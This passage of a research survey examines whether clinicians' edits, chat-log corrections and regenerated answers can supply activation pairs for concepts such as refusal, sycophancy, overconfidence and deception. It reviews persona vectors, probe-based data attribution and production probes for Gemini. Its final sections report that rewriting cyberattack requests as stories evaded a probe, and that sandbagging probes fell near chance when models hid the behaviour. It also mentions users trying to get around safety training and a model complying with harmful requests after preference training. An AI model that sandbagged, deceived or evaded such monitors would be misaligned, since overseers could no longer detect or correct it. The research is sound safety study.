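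The balance equation cannot account for information that only the user has, because q depends only on the context and the draft. Suppose a patient's potassium result is missing from the model's input. The result is 3.1 in half of such cases and 5.8 in the other half, and the clinician almost always writes the true value, whatever the draft contains. Averaged over patients, clinicians change 3.1 to 5.8 as often as they change 5.8 to 3.1, so the equation can still hold. But the "ideal" model it describes would almost never leave the result out. It would make up a value, writing 3.1 and 5.8 equally often, and would be wrong in half of these cases.

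Hidden information can also mean that no single ideal model satisfies the equation. Each clinician's edits may satisfy it given the facts that clinician knows, but when there are three or more possible texts, the averaged edits may not satisfy it for any ideal model.

All three signals are misleading in the potassium example. Used as a demonstration, the edited note teaches the model to state results it has not seen. Used as a preference, it teaches the model to favour notes that contain a result. The amount of editing may be the worst signal, because adding "potassium was 3.1" to a draft that lacks it takes three words, while correcting a wrong number takes one. A model that minimises editing should therefore guess. Jeong and colleagues tested only the first effect, and their results match it.

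The experiments by Misra and colleagues could not have revealed the problem, because the simulated users' preferences were about style and depended on the type of document, which a model can usually recognise from the text. Gao and colleagues, who designed the tasks, acknowledge that real preferences may depend on information missing from the context.

### Splitting one edit into several pairs

No published study appears to have built concept directions from clinicians' edits, so what they could contribute has to be inferred. The most useful idea to borrow from Jeong and colleagues is the atomic edit. Suppose a clinician makes a drug name more specific, softens a diagnosis and adds a test result. The difference in activations between the draft and the final note mixes all three changes. Applying each edit to the draft separately gives three pairs of notes, each much closer to a hand-built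 contrast pair. This would also make it easier to meet the sparse shift autoencoder's requirement that concepts sometimes change separately.

The filter that reverses ungrounded edits can reverse any other edit too, so much of the tooling for making contrast pairs already exists. After each reversal, GPT-5.5 repaired broken sentences, which is helpful for training but would add GPT-5.5's own wording to a contrast pair. Training Qwen without these repairs gave similar results, so a researcher could leave them out. The broken grammar might then affect the activations, so both versions are worth trying.

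An edit made with one intention can still change more than one concept. Replacing "antibiotics" with "vancomycin" makes the text more specific and names a particular drug. The drug will vary from note to note, so averaging across notes should remove most of its effect. The effect of length is harder to remove, because an edit that adds missing information nearly always makes the note longer.

Ungrounded additions could serve as natural examples of unsupported content, a concept that matters for detecting made-up claims. Comparing them with the draft would mix lack of support with length and with the change of author. A better comparison would be between two kinds of addition:

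1. Run the model with its original input in context, and record how activations change when an addition that the input supports goes into the draft.
2. Do the same for additions that the input does not support.
3. Subtract the average change for supported additions from the average change for unsupported ones.

Both kinds of addition lengthen the note and come from the same editor, so the effects of length and editor should largely cancel when the two are compared. But their subject matter may differ. For example, unsupported additions might more often describe what a clinician saw during an examination, while supported ones repeat test results. A researcher should therefore match the additions by subject.

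Random tagging errors would shrink the difference between the two groups' averages but not change its direction. For example, if 22% of each group belonged in the other, the difference would shrink to 56% of its true size. Errors that depend on the subject or the wording would also change the direction.

The MIMIC-III data would suit a first test. The tagger marked roughly 36,000 of the edits to Llama's drafts (about 28%) as ungrounded, although not all of these are additions. The models that wrote the drafts are open, so a researcher with access to the records could recover their activations for each draft. But the edits come from GPT-5.5 rather than from ordinary use.

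It would also be unclear what the direction represents. A clinician's unsupported addition is usually true, while a model's unsupported claim may be invented, and the model may or may not represent "this is not in the records" the same way when it reads the former as when it produces the latter. Checking whether the direction detects claims the model invented would help settle this.

### Which safety concepts these edits contain

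Overconfidence is the most promising safety concept in these edits, apart from unsupported content. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counted words that express uncertainty in 62,811 pairs of draft and final note sections, focusing on replacements within sentences. About 90% of sections had no replacement that involved hedging. Of the rest, 3,440 became less certain, 2,516 more certain, and 612 did not shift overall.

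That gives almost 6,000 pairs in which expressed certainty changed. Some edits added hedging and others removed it, so averaging the final sections minus the drafts would cancel about 84% of the total change if every shift were the same size. To avoid this, a researcher could use the word list to identify the more hedged version in each pair, then subtract the less hedged version from it before averaging.

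However, the word list counts "or" and "if" as hedges, and eight of the ten most common replacements involve one of them, such as "or" becoming "if". Many of these edits probably change the wording but not the confidence expressed. The clearest change in confidence among the common replacements, "likely" becoming "possibly", occurred only 71 times. Clinicians may also hedge for reasons other than the evidence. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as possible legal protection. A direction built from these edits might therefore represent cautious medical writing more than the model's uncertainty.

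Some other studies compare drafts with final notes for wording that could matter for fairness or tone. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares their use of stigmatising language, and *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies shifts from everyday to clinical wording. The shift to clinical wording would be a useful control, even though everyday wording is not a safety problem, because a good direction for overconfidence should not also make text sound more medical.

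Clinicians' edits are unlikely to help with refusal or sycophancy. Guo and colleagues developed their 11 labels from the edits, and none covers refusal, flattery or deception. The closest label, for empathy and politeness, applied to 3.1% of units and covers additions such as "It was a pleasure to see" the patient. An AI scribe summarises a conversation, so it rarely has a request to refuse or a user's opinion to agree with.

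Deception is hard to identify from clinicians' edits because a clinician who finds a false statement corrects it the same way whether the model misheard the conversation, guessed, or had accurate information and wrote something else. The edit shows that the statement was wrong, but not what the model represented when writing it.

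## Corrections and regenerated answers in public chat logs

Logs of general-purpose chatbots contain refusals, which are almost absent from clinicians' notes. They also record how users respond to an answer, and sometimes what users thought was wrong with it. Liu and colleagues studied these responses in two public collections. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their chat logs, so it mostly reflects everyday tasks. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the site now called LMArena, where people go to test models. Its conversations are shorter than WildChat's and include more ill-defined requests.

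### Finding the feedback

Liu and colleagues used six labels: positive feedback, no feedback, and the four negative types (rephrasing, complaint, complaint with a correction, and request for missing information). They labelled every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, whereas earlier researchers had labelled only scattered messages.

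Two of the researchers independently labelled about 54 of the conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether the feedback was positive, negative or absent, and 0.60 for all six labels. People can therefore usually agree that a user is dissatisfied, but they agree less about the type of dissatisfaction, even though the type is a better hint about which concept should change.

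Automatic detection was much worse. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback contained any. These figures are uncertain because the model's accuracy scores are inconsistent. It reportedly labelled 55% of messages correctly when choosing between positive, negative and no feedback, but only 42% when choosing between feedback and no feedback. Merging the positive and negative labels can't make a correct answer wrong, so the two scores cannot describe the same messages and labels. In the three-way results, precision for negative feedback was 30% and recall was 58%.

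Estimates of how common feedback is also vary widely. Liu and colleagues found feedback in about nine in ten of the WildChat follow-up messages they labelled, while *WildReward* found it in 18% of the sample it classified automatically. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, because it is often unclear whether a more detailed request is a complaint about the last answer or the next step in the task.

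### Refusals and misplaced praise

To find refusals in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses that users had praised, 1,000 that users had criticised and 1,000 at random from each dataset, then grouped them by text embedding. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. The share was about the same among praised and criticised responses, so searching for complaints is not an efficient way to find refusals. In LMArena's side-by-side votes, by contrast, users strongly disfavoured refusals.

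Praise does not always mean a response was safe. Requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones, and Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise models for answering inappropriate requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some users praised the model to encourage it while trying to get around its safety training.

A few misplaced complaints can also do a lot of damage. *WildReward* describes a reward model trained on about 186,000 labelled responses from WildChat. The researchers found only 572 cases in which a user had objected to a justified refusal, and corrected those labels. Without the corrections, the reward model's accuracy at preferring refusals when requests were sensitive fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring helpful answers when requests were harmless rose from 72.0% to 97.0%.

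Users' behaviour can mislead in the same way as their words. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) used logs from the chatbot BlenderBot to favour responses that kept conversations going. The resulting models produced more controversial or unfriendly messages.

### The answer before and after a correction

An answer and its corrected version seem like a natural pair because the same model usually wrote both. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to judge whether the second answer was better. They gave it the user's request and the feedback in one test, and only the request in the other. They also had GPT-4o-mini write a fresh answer from the request alone and a revised answer that used the feedback.

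| Answers compared (win rate of the first one named) | LMSYS, feedback shown | LMSYS, not shown | WildChat, feedback shown | WildChat, not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's corrected answer against its first answer | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini's revised answer against the original model's first answer | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini's fresh answer against the original model's first answer | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
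| GPT-4o-mini's revised answer against its own fresh answer | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

When the reward model was given only the original request, the corrected answers ranked below the first answers almost three times out of four, probably because feedback often changes the task. If a user asks for a plot and then for a label on its y-axis, the second answer may address only the label. The difference in activations would then reflect the change of task as well as any change in the concept of interest. Some corrections also fail. Even when the reward model was given the feedback, the corrected answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M ranked above the first answers only 58% of the time.

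Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on GPT-4o-mini's answers, with mixed results. Training on revised answers to WildChat requests raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, from 6.09 to 6.86, while training on fresh answers to the same requests raised it to 6.38. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, revised answers lowered Vicuna's score from 26.0 to 23.4, while fresh answers raised it to 28.0. The other model, Mistral, improved on WildBench with either kind of answer, but it scored 51.7 with fresh answers and only 31.8 with revised ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to infer unstated wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. If so, the revisions change more than the fault the user pointed out.

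Corrections might still be useful for studying sycophancy. A model is being sycophantic if it abandons a correct answer because the user objects, but not if it fixes a wrong one. Both kinds of pair include criticism and a changed answer, so subtracting one group's average activation difference from the other's should remove much of what they share. A researcher would need questions with checkable answers to tell the groups apart. No study appears to have tried this on logs.

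### Pairs completed by a model

Instead of using the corrected answer in the log, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, had a model write a better one. They started with 148,715 WildChat conversations that had more than one turn:

1. GPT-4 looked for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. It marked 27,711 messages in 13,582 conversations as dissatisfied.
2. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, such as precise answers that were not too elementary.
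3. The response that had prompted the complaint became the dispreferred response.
4. GPT-4 wrote a preferred response, following the summary and an added instruction that the response should be safe.

This produced 20,281 pairs. The labels in step 1 are rough, since GPT-4's agreement with human annotators on dissatisfaction had a kappa of 0.50.

Shi and colleagues call the pairs "semi-synthetic", and only the dispreferred half comes from ordinary use. The user never saw the preferred response, so nobody knows whether it would have satisfied them. It also came from a newer model than the logged response, so the two differ in general style as well as in whatever the user complained about. The safety instruction is a particular problem for studying refusal, because if a user complained that the model had refused a harmful request, the "preferred" response may be another refusal.

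Shi and colleagues also made versions in which one open model wrote both responses but was given the summary of the user's wishes for only one of them. After filtering, these versions had between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs. They avoid the difference in house style, but they are contrast pairs, because the researchers prompted the model to make the two responses differ. They may still be a useful compromise, since the requests and complaints come from real users.

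In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) similarly had a model turn feedback into rules and revise its answer to follow them. They point out that when feedback differs greatly from what the model would have suggested, the model cannot distinguish new information from a user's mistake. Automatic filtering may therefore discard some of the most informative corrections.

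### What the 2026 studies change

More recent methods extract more information from each message. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits feedback into separate requests, much as Jeong and colleagues split clinicians' edits, and sorts the requests by their relation to the original task. In WildChat feedback, Qwen3-8B classed 19.4% of the requests as things that any valid answer needed and 42.9% as optional refinements. The remaining 37.7% did not reliably indicate how to improve the answer, for example because they were unrelated new requests. The first group is the most useful for natural pairs because the correction leaves the task unchanged.

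Li and colleagues also compared real users with simulated ones. A language model judged whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Real feedback met all three criteria for 50.4% of tasks, and simulated feedback did for 97.0%. The gap was nearly as large after they matched the types of task, so results with simulated users probably overstate what logs can provide.

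Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid the corrected answer altogether. They run a model over the first answer twice, once with only the conversation so far and once with the user's next message added as a hint. For each token yᵢ of the answer, they calculate

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎),

where x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, y₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer up to that token and π is the probability that the model gives the token. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The extra words become less likely once the model has seen the complaint, so their Aᵢ is negative and training makes them rarer. In the examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined, unrelated follow-ups gave values close to zero.

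Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, using the original follow-up messages and not GPT-4's rewritten answers, raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts rose from 14.0 to 15.5. With 14,000 random WildChat conversations, the win rate rose only to 50.7% and the mathematics and coding score fell to 13.4. Real follow-ups are therefore useful for training, but they are more useful when the conversations are selected for containing feedback.

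The same comparison could probably supply activation pairs. The answer's text is identical in both runs, so its length and wording cannot cause the difference. The added message would also affect the activations, but a researcher could estimate that effect from unrelated follow-ups and subtract it. A direction computed from these pairs might still represent "the user objected to the tone" rather than tone itself. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared only token probabilities, and they warn that their method cannot distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to make a model unsafe.

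*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to the whole procedure. It applies the standard contrast-pair recipe to one user's conversations, pairing the model's first reply in each conversation with a later reply that follows feedback. However, the users were simulated. A language model played 40 people based on LinkedIn profiles, and each simulated person had 60 four-round conversations with each of two Qwen3 models.

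A second language model, which also saw the profiles, compared answers on new topics. In the best configuration, steering raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, a score based on pairwise wins, from 1364 to 1605, a gap that normally means winning about 80% of comparisons. But in a test with five users, a user's own vector scored only 32 to 72 points higher than other users' vectors, which means winning about 55% to 60% of comparisons. This suggests much of the benefit came from changes that most of the simulated users wanted. The ratings don't measure which concepts changed, and Wang and colleagues caution that some users may prefer sycophancy or unwarranted confidence.

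### Regenerated answers

Regeneration avoids most of the problems with corrections because the task stays the same and neither answer has criticism in its context. The same model also writes both answers, unless the service switched models in between.

No public log of a general-purpose assistant appears to mark regenerated answers. *ShareChat* (2025) presents 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. It keeps several features that other logs lose, such as reasoning traces and source links, but does not list regenerations among them.

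A dataset from the chat-app company Chai Research is a partial exception. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a public release of 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot response, with a flag for whether the user asked for another. The paper does not mention a link between the original response and its replacement, though matching conversations with identical histories might recover some pairs. The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels to play friends, mentors and fictional characters, so the dataset is a poor source of assistant refusals.

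No study appears to have measured why people regenerate answers. Irvine and colleagues assume that a retry means dissatisfaction, and their results give this some support. When they used a reward model to choose responses that users were unlikely to retry, 24.7% more users were still active after 30 days than without a reward model. But in the forum post *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a user describes regenerating answers to collect several versions and choose the best. Pairs of answers from such users are still useful for finding directions, as long as the researcher doesn't treat the first answer as a failure.

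The pairs may also not vary enough. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt five times at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model, had answers with different labels.

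A user who regenerates once sees only two answers, which are less likely to differ than five. On average, 92.6% to 96.4% of the five answers to a prompt had the most common label. This implies that two random answers to the same prompt differ in label about 5% to 15% of the time. Since the models refused most of the prompts, a refusal would become a partial or full answer on the next attempt in roughly 3% to 9% of cases.

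The differences were also concentrated in certain topics. By Larsen's measure, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the self-harm requests. A direction built from these pairs might therefore capture hesitation over copyright more than refusal of dangerous requests. Some of the differences also come from the labelling, since two judging models agreed on only 89.1% of the answers that both labelled.

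Instead of relying on users to regenerate answers, researchers can take prompts from a log and sample an open model repeatedly. At temperature 1.0, Llama 3.1 8B gave differently labeled answers to the same prompt for about 200 of Larsen's prompts. The log would then supply realistic requests, including borderline ones that a researcher might not think to write.

### How many pairs a million conversations would yield

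The published figures allow a rough count for a million conversations in which the user writes more than once. Several steps require guesses, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

For corrections, Shi and colleagues' figures imply about 186,000 complaints per million conversations. If half are specific enough to use, as Li and colleagues found, and 74% of those lead to a better answer, as in Liu and colleagues' WildChat test, about 69,000 usable pairs remain. If a tenth of those pairs concern a common concept, such as the amount of detail in an answer, that concept has about 7,000 pairs.

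If 1% of complaints follow a refusal, the upper end for WildChat, there are about 1,900 such complaints. If the model then answers in a quarter of these cases, about 470 pairs remain. The model also gives in to pressure in these pairs, so they would mix refusal with something close to sycophancy.

Deception here means stating something that the model represents as false. A million conversations with four responses each give 4 million responses. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, users object to a tenth of those, and the next answer is honest half the time, there are 20 pairs of a deceptive answer and an honest one.

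Suppose that users regenerate 5% of 4 million responses and that the log keeps both versions, which gives 200,000 pairs. If a tenth of the pairs differ clearly in detail, that is 20,000 pairs. If 1% of responses are refusals and 6% of the regenerated refusals become answers, there are about 120 pairs for refusal. If users regenerate 20 deceptive responses and half become honest, there are 10 pairs for deception.

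| Concept | Correction pairs | Regeneration pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| Refusal | 470 | 120 |
| Deception | 20 | 10 |

The retry rate is one of the least certain inputs. Using Chai's retry rate of 20% would make the figures in the regeneration column four times as large. Using *WildReward*'s estimate that 17% of follow-ups are negative would nearly triple the first two correction figures.

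A precise average requires between about 140 and 3,700 pairs, depending on how consistent the pairs are. A million conversations would therefore be plenty for the amount of detail and might be enough for refusal, but would be far too few for deception at the assumed rate.

A larger log would contain more deceptive answers, but they would be no easier to recognise. If a tenth of the 186,000 complaints concern factual errors, the 40 deceptive answers that users object to are among about 18,600 complaints. A detector that found all 40 but also wrongly flagged 1% of honest mistakes would flag about 186 of those mistakes, so more than four in five flagged answers would be honest mistakes. That share would stay the same in a log a thousand times larger.

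## Reading model activations on real conversations

If a log has too few examples of a concept to compute its direction, a researcher can get the direction elsewhere and use the log only to find more examples. Several studies that combine activations with real conversations do this, which tests whether a direction computed from generated contrasts works on ordinary text. Others build the direction at least partly from real data, which is closer to learning from natural pairs.

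### Ranking logged answers

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions for the traits evil, sycophancy and hallucination (a tendency to make up information). An automated system takes a description of each trait and generates prompts that draw out opposite behaviours. The persona vector is the difference in activations between answers that show the trait and answers that don't, so it uses no user data.

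The Anthropic team then ranked samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M by projection difference, an estimate of how much training on a sample would strengthen a trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write it as

P = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where v is the persona vector, x is the prompt, y is the answer in the data, y′ is the answer the model itself gives to x, and a is the activation. A high score means that the logged answer lies further along v than what the model would have written anyway.

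The subtraction pairs the log's single answer to each prompt with a generated one. The two answers come from different models, because LMSYS-Chat-1M dates from 2023 and the team tested newer models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A style difference that was the same in every pair would add the same amount to every score and leave the ranking unchanged, but one that varied with the topic would distort the ranking.

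The projection score is also affected by concepts whose directions overlap with the target's. In the toy model, let v be (1, 0), the refusal direction scaled to length 1. If the logged answer is an apologetic refusal and the model would have apologised but complied, the difference is (2, 0) and the score is 2. If both answers comply and only the logged one apologises, the difference is (1, 2) and the score is 1, although neither answer refuses. The toy probe, with weights (0.5, −0.25), would correctly score the second pair 0.

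To test the ranking, the Anthropic team fine-tuned models on high-scoring, random and low-scoring samples. Models trained on high-scoring samples showed more of the trait than those trained on random ones, and models trained on low-scoring samples typically showed less. The pattern held even when a language model first removed samples that explicitly showed the trait. Some samples that a language-model judge failed to flag were not obvious to people either. For example, requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to underspecified questions encouraged hallucination.

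Ordinary conversations therefore vary enough along these directions to change a model's behaviour. But the test doesn't show that each direction captures a single concept, because training on the top-ranked samples strengthens whatever they share. A vector that mixed sycophancy with warmth could also pass.

Kowal and colleagues show that projection difference is a rough approximation of an older tool, the influence function, which estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. They apply it to the strength of v in the model's activations on a test prompt. The full formula includes a correction for the curvature of the training loss and a matrix that describes how learning from the training prompt carries over to the test prompt. Replacing both with the identity matrix, and the remaining gradient with the difference between the two activations, gives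 projection difference.

Without that matrix, the score contains no information about how training on one kind of text affects behaviour on another. This may explain why projection worked well when the harmful training data resembled the test questions but was less reliable when the training data were wrong answers to mathematics problems. Projection is much faster, however, taking 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for the full calculation. An even simpler score, v · a(x, y), took 57 seconds because it does not need the model's own answer.

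Kowal and colleagues also tried these scores on OASST1, a collection of assistant-style conversations written by people. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but also its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the simpler score ranked safest gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may partly come from using less data, since it generally rose with the amount of training. The direction again came from other data and was only applied to OASST1.

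A ranking of this kind can find only traits chosen in advance. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) makes this criticism of its own detector, which used eight persona directions to compare two training corpora that implanted the same false facts in different ways. The directions had perfectly separated held-out examples of their traits. Between the corpora, only sycophancy differed consistently on all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations, and it was the hardest trait to interpret as a sign of misalignment. Evil and callousness tended to differ in the opposite direction.

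### Tracing behaviour to preference pairs

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, starts from a change in behaviour instead of a named trait. It covers the open model OLMo 2 7B before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the accepted response in each preference pair over the rejected one. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests if they came with an instruction about format. For example, it complied 95% of the time when asked for a message of "no more than 50 words" spreading false information about a competitor, but always refused the same request without the word limit.

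Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the 150 that the model complied with only after DPO and only with the added instruction. They ran the old and new answers to each request through the pre-DPO model, subtracted the old answer's activation from the new one's, and averaged the 150 differences to get a probe vector. For each of the 378,000 DPO pairs, they subtracted the rejected response's activation from the accepted one's. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe vector.

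Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs cut it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Rankings by a language-model judge and by a gradient-based method were less effective than the probe at this size, but both were more effective when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Ranking the whole data set cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge.

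The researchers derived this direction from text written by models, not from real conversations. Grok wrote the requests behind the probe, 20 language models wrote the responses in the DPO data, and GPT-4o graded them. The researchers first noticed the behaviour in real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which also supplied the 120 prompts for the final test. Researchers can therefore find a problem worth studying in conversation logs even if the logs don't contain enough pairs to study it.

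Adding the probe vector to the pre-DPO model made it comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but hardly affected its answers to plain harmful requests. The vector is therefore more specific than a reversed general refusal direction. It may still capture other usual differences between compliant responses and refusals, such as length, and retraining on the filtered data cannot rule this out.

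Dropping every pair that involved any of the four worst of the 20 models cut the behaviour by 84%. The most effective choice of four came from a variant that compared each pair with each of the 150 vectors and kept the closest match, which suggests that averaging discarded useful information.

In another experiment, Goodfire used real users' prompts, drawn at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, to produce vectors. Each vector was the difference between the old and new models' answers to a prompt. The researchers clustered these vectors by their similarity to the DPO pairs. Separate clusters appeared for harmful compliance, formatting and wordier greetings, although nobody had named those concepts beforehand. The clusters were rough. Two showed more compliance with harmful requests, but in one of them the training pairs favoured refusal.

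A developer that keeps an old version of its model could make pairs like these from its own log and train an SSAE on the differences. The house-style problem with comparing two versions would remain.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* summarises a larger study, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which mostly used Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs. The method reads features from a model's activations before preference training. For each cluster of prompts, it subtracts a feature's strength in the rejected responses from its strength in the chosen ones. Goodfire's data explorer also splits the data in half and checks that the difference has the same sign in both halves. The method predicted which behaviours DPO would strengthen or weaken with an R² of 0.9, accounting for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned.

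General tests found almost no change in sycophancy after DPO, but the model had begun to praise users who asked nonsensical, profound-sounding questions about physics. Averaging over all the pairs would probably have hidden this. A sycophancy direction learned from a log could have the same weakness if the log's users flatter themselves, and get flattered, mainly on a few subjects.

Dolci is a training set, not a deployment log, and the study depended on unusual access. Goodfire could use the individual preference pairs, intermediate versions of the model and the training recipes, according to Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops the Olmo models. Researchers with a public chat log from a closed model have none of these.

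Finding the relevant examples does not guarantee that removing them will help. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples. They ranked the examples for each of seven behaviours, using probes, a language-model judge and other methods, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. This clearly worked better than random removal only for refusal. Only about 0.2% of the examples called users' feelings or concerns valid, yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less.

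Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours, but not refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already given the model an assistant persona with most of these habits, and that any fine-tuning as an assistant would bring them out. If so, poor filtering results are not evidence that the probe had the wrong direction. In a simpler test, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Removing the half that the probe ranked highest cut misaligned answers from 18.7% to 2.7%, while removing a random half cut them only to 13.9%.

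Filtering is also a harder test than the one Anthropic used for persona vectors. Anthropic trained models on samples from the extremes of the ranking, while Rosser and Lee's main experiments left at least three quarters of the data in place. For refusal, the results of both kinds of test are consistent with Goodfire's finding that a limited set of examples teaches the behaviour and that activations can help find those examples.

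### Vectors from users' own histories

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet Pilot*, built steering vectors from records of what individual users had written or done, to personalise a model without retraining it. The work on persona vectors and data attribution instead took its directions from generated text or existing features.

For each past query xᵢ and recorded response yᵢ, the method runs the same text through the model twice. The first run includes relevant items from the same user's history, c⁺, and the second includes items sampled from other users' histories, c⁻. The vector is

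Δᵢ = ā(yᵢ | xᵢ, c⁺) − ā(yᵢ | xᵢ, c⁻),

where ā is the average activation over the tokens of the response. The response is identical in both runs, so its wording and length cannot cause the difference. This resembles the comparison that Kleine Buening and colleagues made with token probabilities, but with a user's history in place of a follow-up message.

Du and colleagues compute two such vectors in a chosen layer, one after the attention step and one from the feed-forward network that follows it. For each new query, the system finds the user's most similar past interactions, averages their vectors and adds them to the model's activations. It also puts retrieved history in the prompt, so steering supplements the written evidence.

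The tests covered 200 users in each data set. The tasks were to write a news headline in an author's style, write the abstract of a research paper, and choose a web function that carries out a user's request. ROUGE-1 scores the two writing tasks from 0 to 1 by how many words the output shares with the real text. Each row of the table gives the best result on each task among methods of that kind.

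| Method | Headlines (ROUGE-1) | Abstracts (ROUGE-1) | Web functions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user history | 0.143 | 0.350 | 60.2% |
| User history in the prompt | 0.167 | 0.377 | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.178 | 0.385 | 84.0% |
| Other steering methods | 0.171 | 0.395 | 85.0% |
| Fleet Pilot | 0.182 | 0.399 | 85.7% |

Most of the improvement over the unpersonalised model comes from putting the history in the prompt, and steering adds a small but consistent gain. With an average of about six past interactions per user, Fleet Pilot scored 0.392 on abstracts, almost the same as the persona-vector method's 0.391. The attention vector alone sometimes did better than both vectors together, reaching 85.9% on web functions. Steering increased the running time by about 6% to 16%.

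These vectors are derived from users' histories, and they do not isolate a concept. A history reflects a person's subjects, tone, vocabulary and habits all at once, and the method does not separate them. It is also unclear whether the vectors isolate the user, because the method selects the user's own items for relevance to the query but samples other users' items without that requirement, so topic changes along with the person. Du and colleagues acknowledge that topic, length, factual content and shifts in token position may all contribute.

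A cleaner comparison would retrieve equally relevant items from other users. Du and colleagues do not report steering with a different user's vectors, a useful test that Wang and colleagues ran with simulated users. The method matches or beats others at predicting an author's headlines, which shows that the vectors carry useful information but not what that information is.

The data also differ from deployment logs: they are headlines, abstracts and web functions rather than a chatbot's answers, so they offer little evidence about refusal or sycophancy. But the same design could be applied to conversations. A researcher could hold a chatbot's answer fixed and compare the model's activations between histories in which the user welcomed criticism and histories in which the user objected to it. The differences might contain a direction for expected disagreement, which is related to sycophancy.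 An SSAE might separate that direction from the other differences between the groups, if those vary separately.

### Dependence on wording and format

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) train probes to detect requests to Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. They use real traffic, with personal information removed, only as harmless training examples. The short attack prompts come from a set curated by security experts. A probe could partly separate the two by learning how experts' prompts differ from users', so it helps that the training data also include harmless security questions curated by experts. Accuracy still fell when the inputs changed. A linear probe trained without long prompts missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks within very long prompts. A design that scores short windows of text and keeps the highest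 score missed 8.6% of the short attacks and 3.0% of those within very long prompts, but it missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. This work informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini.

Probes can also depend on words that reveal the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports tests on sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Removing tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions to the model or its written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used earlier for preference predictions, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

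The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, barely better than chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

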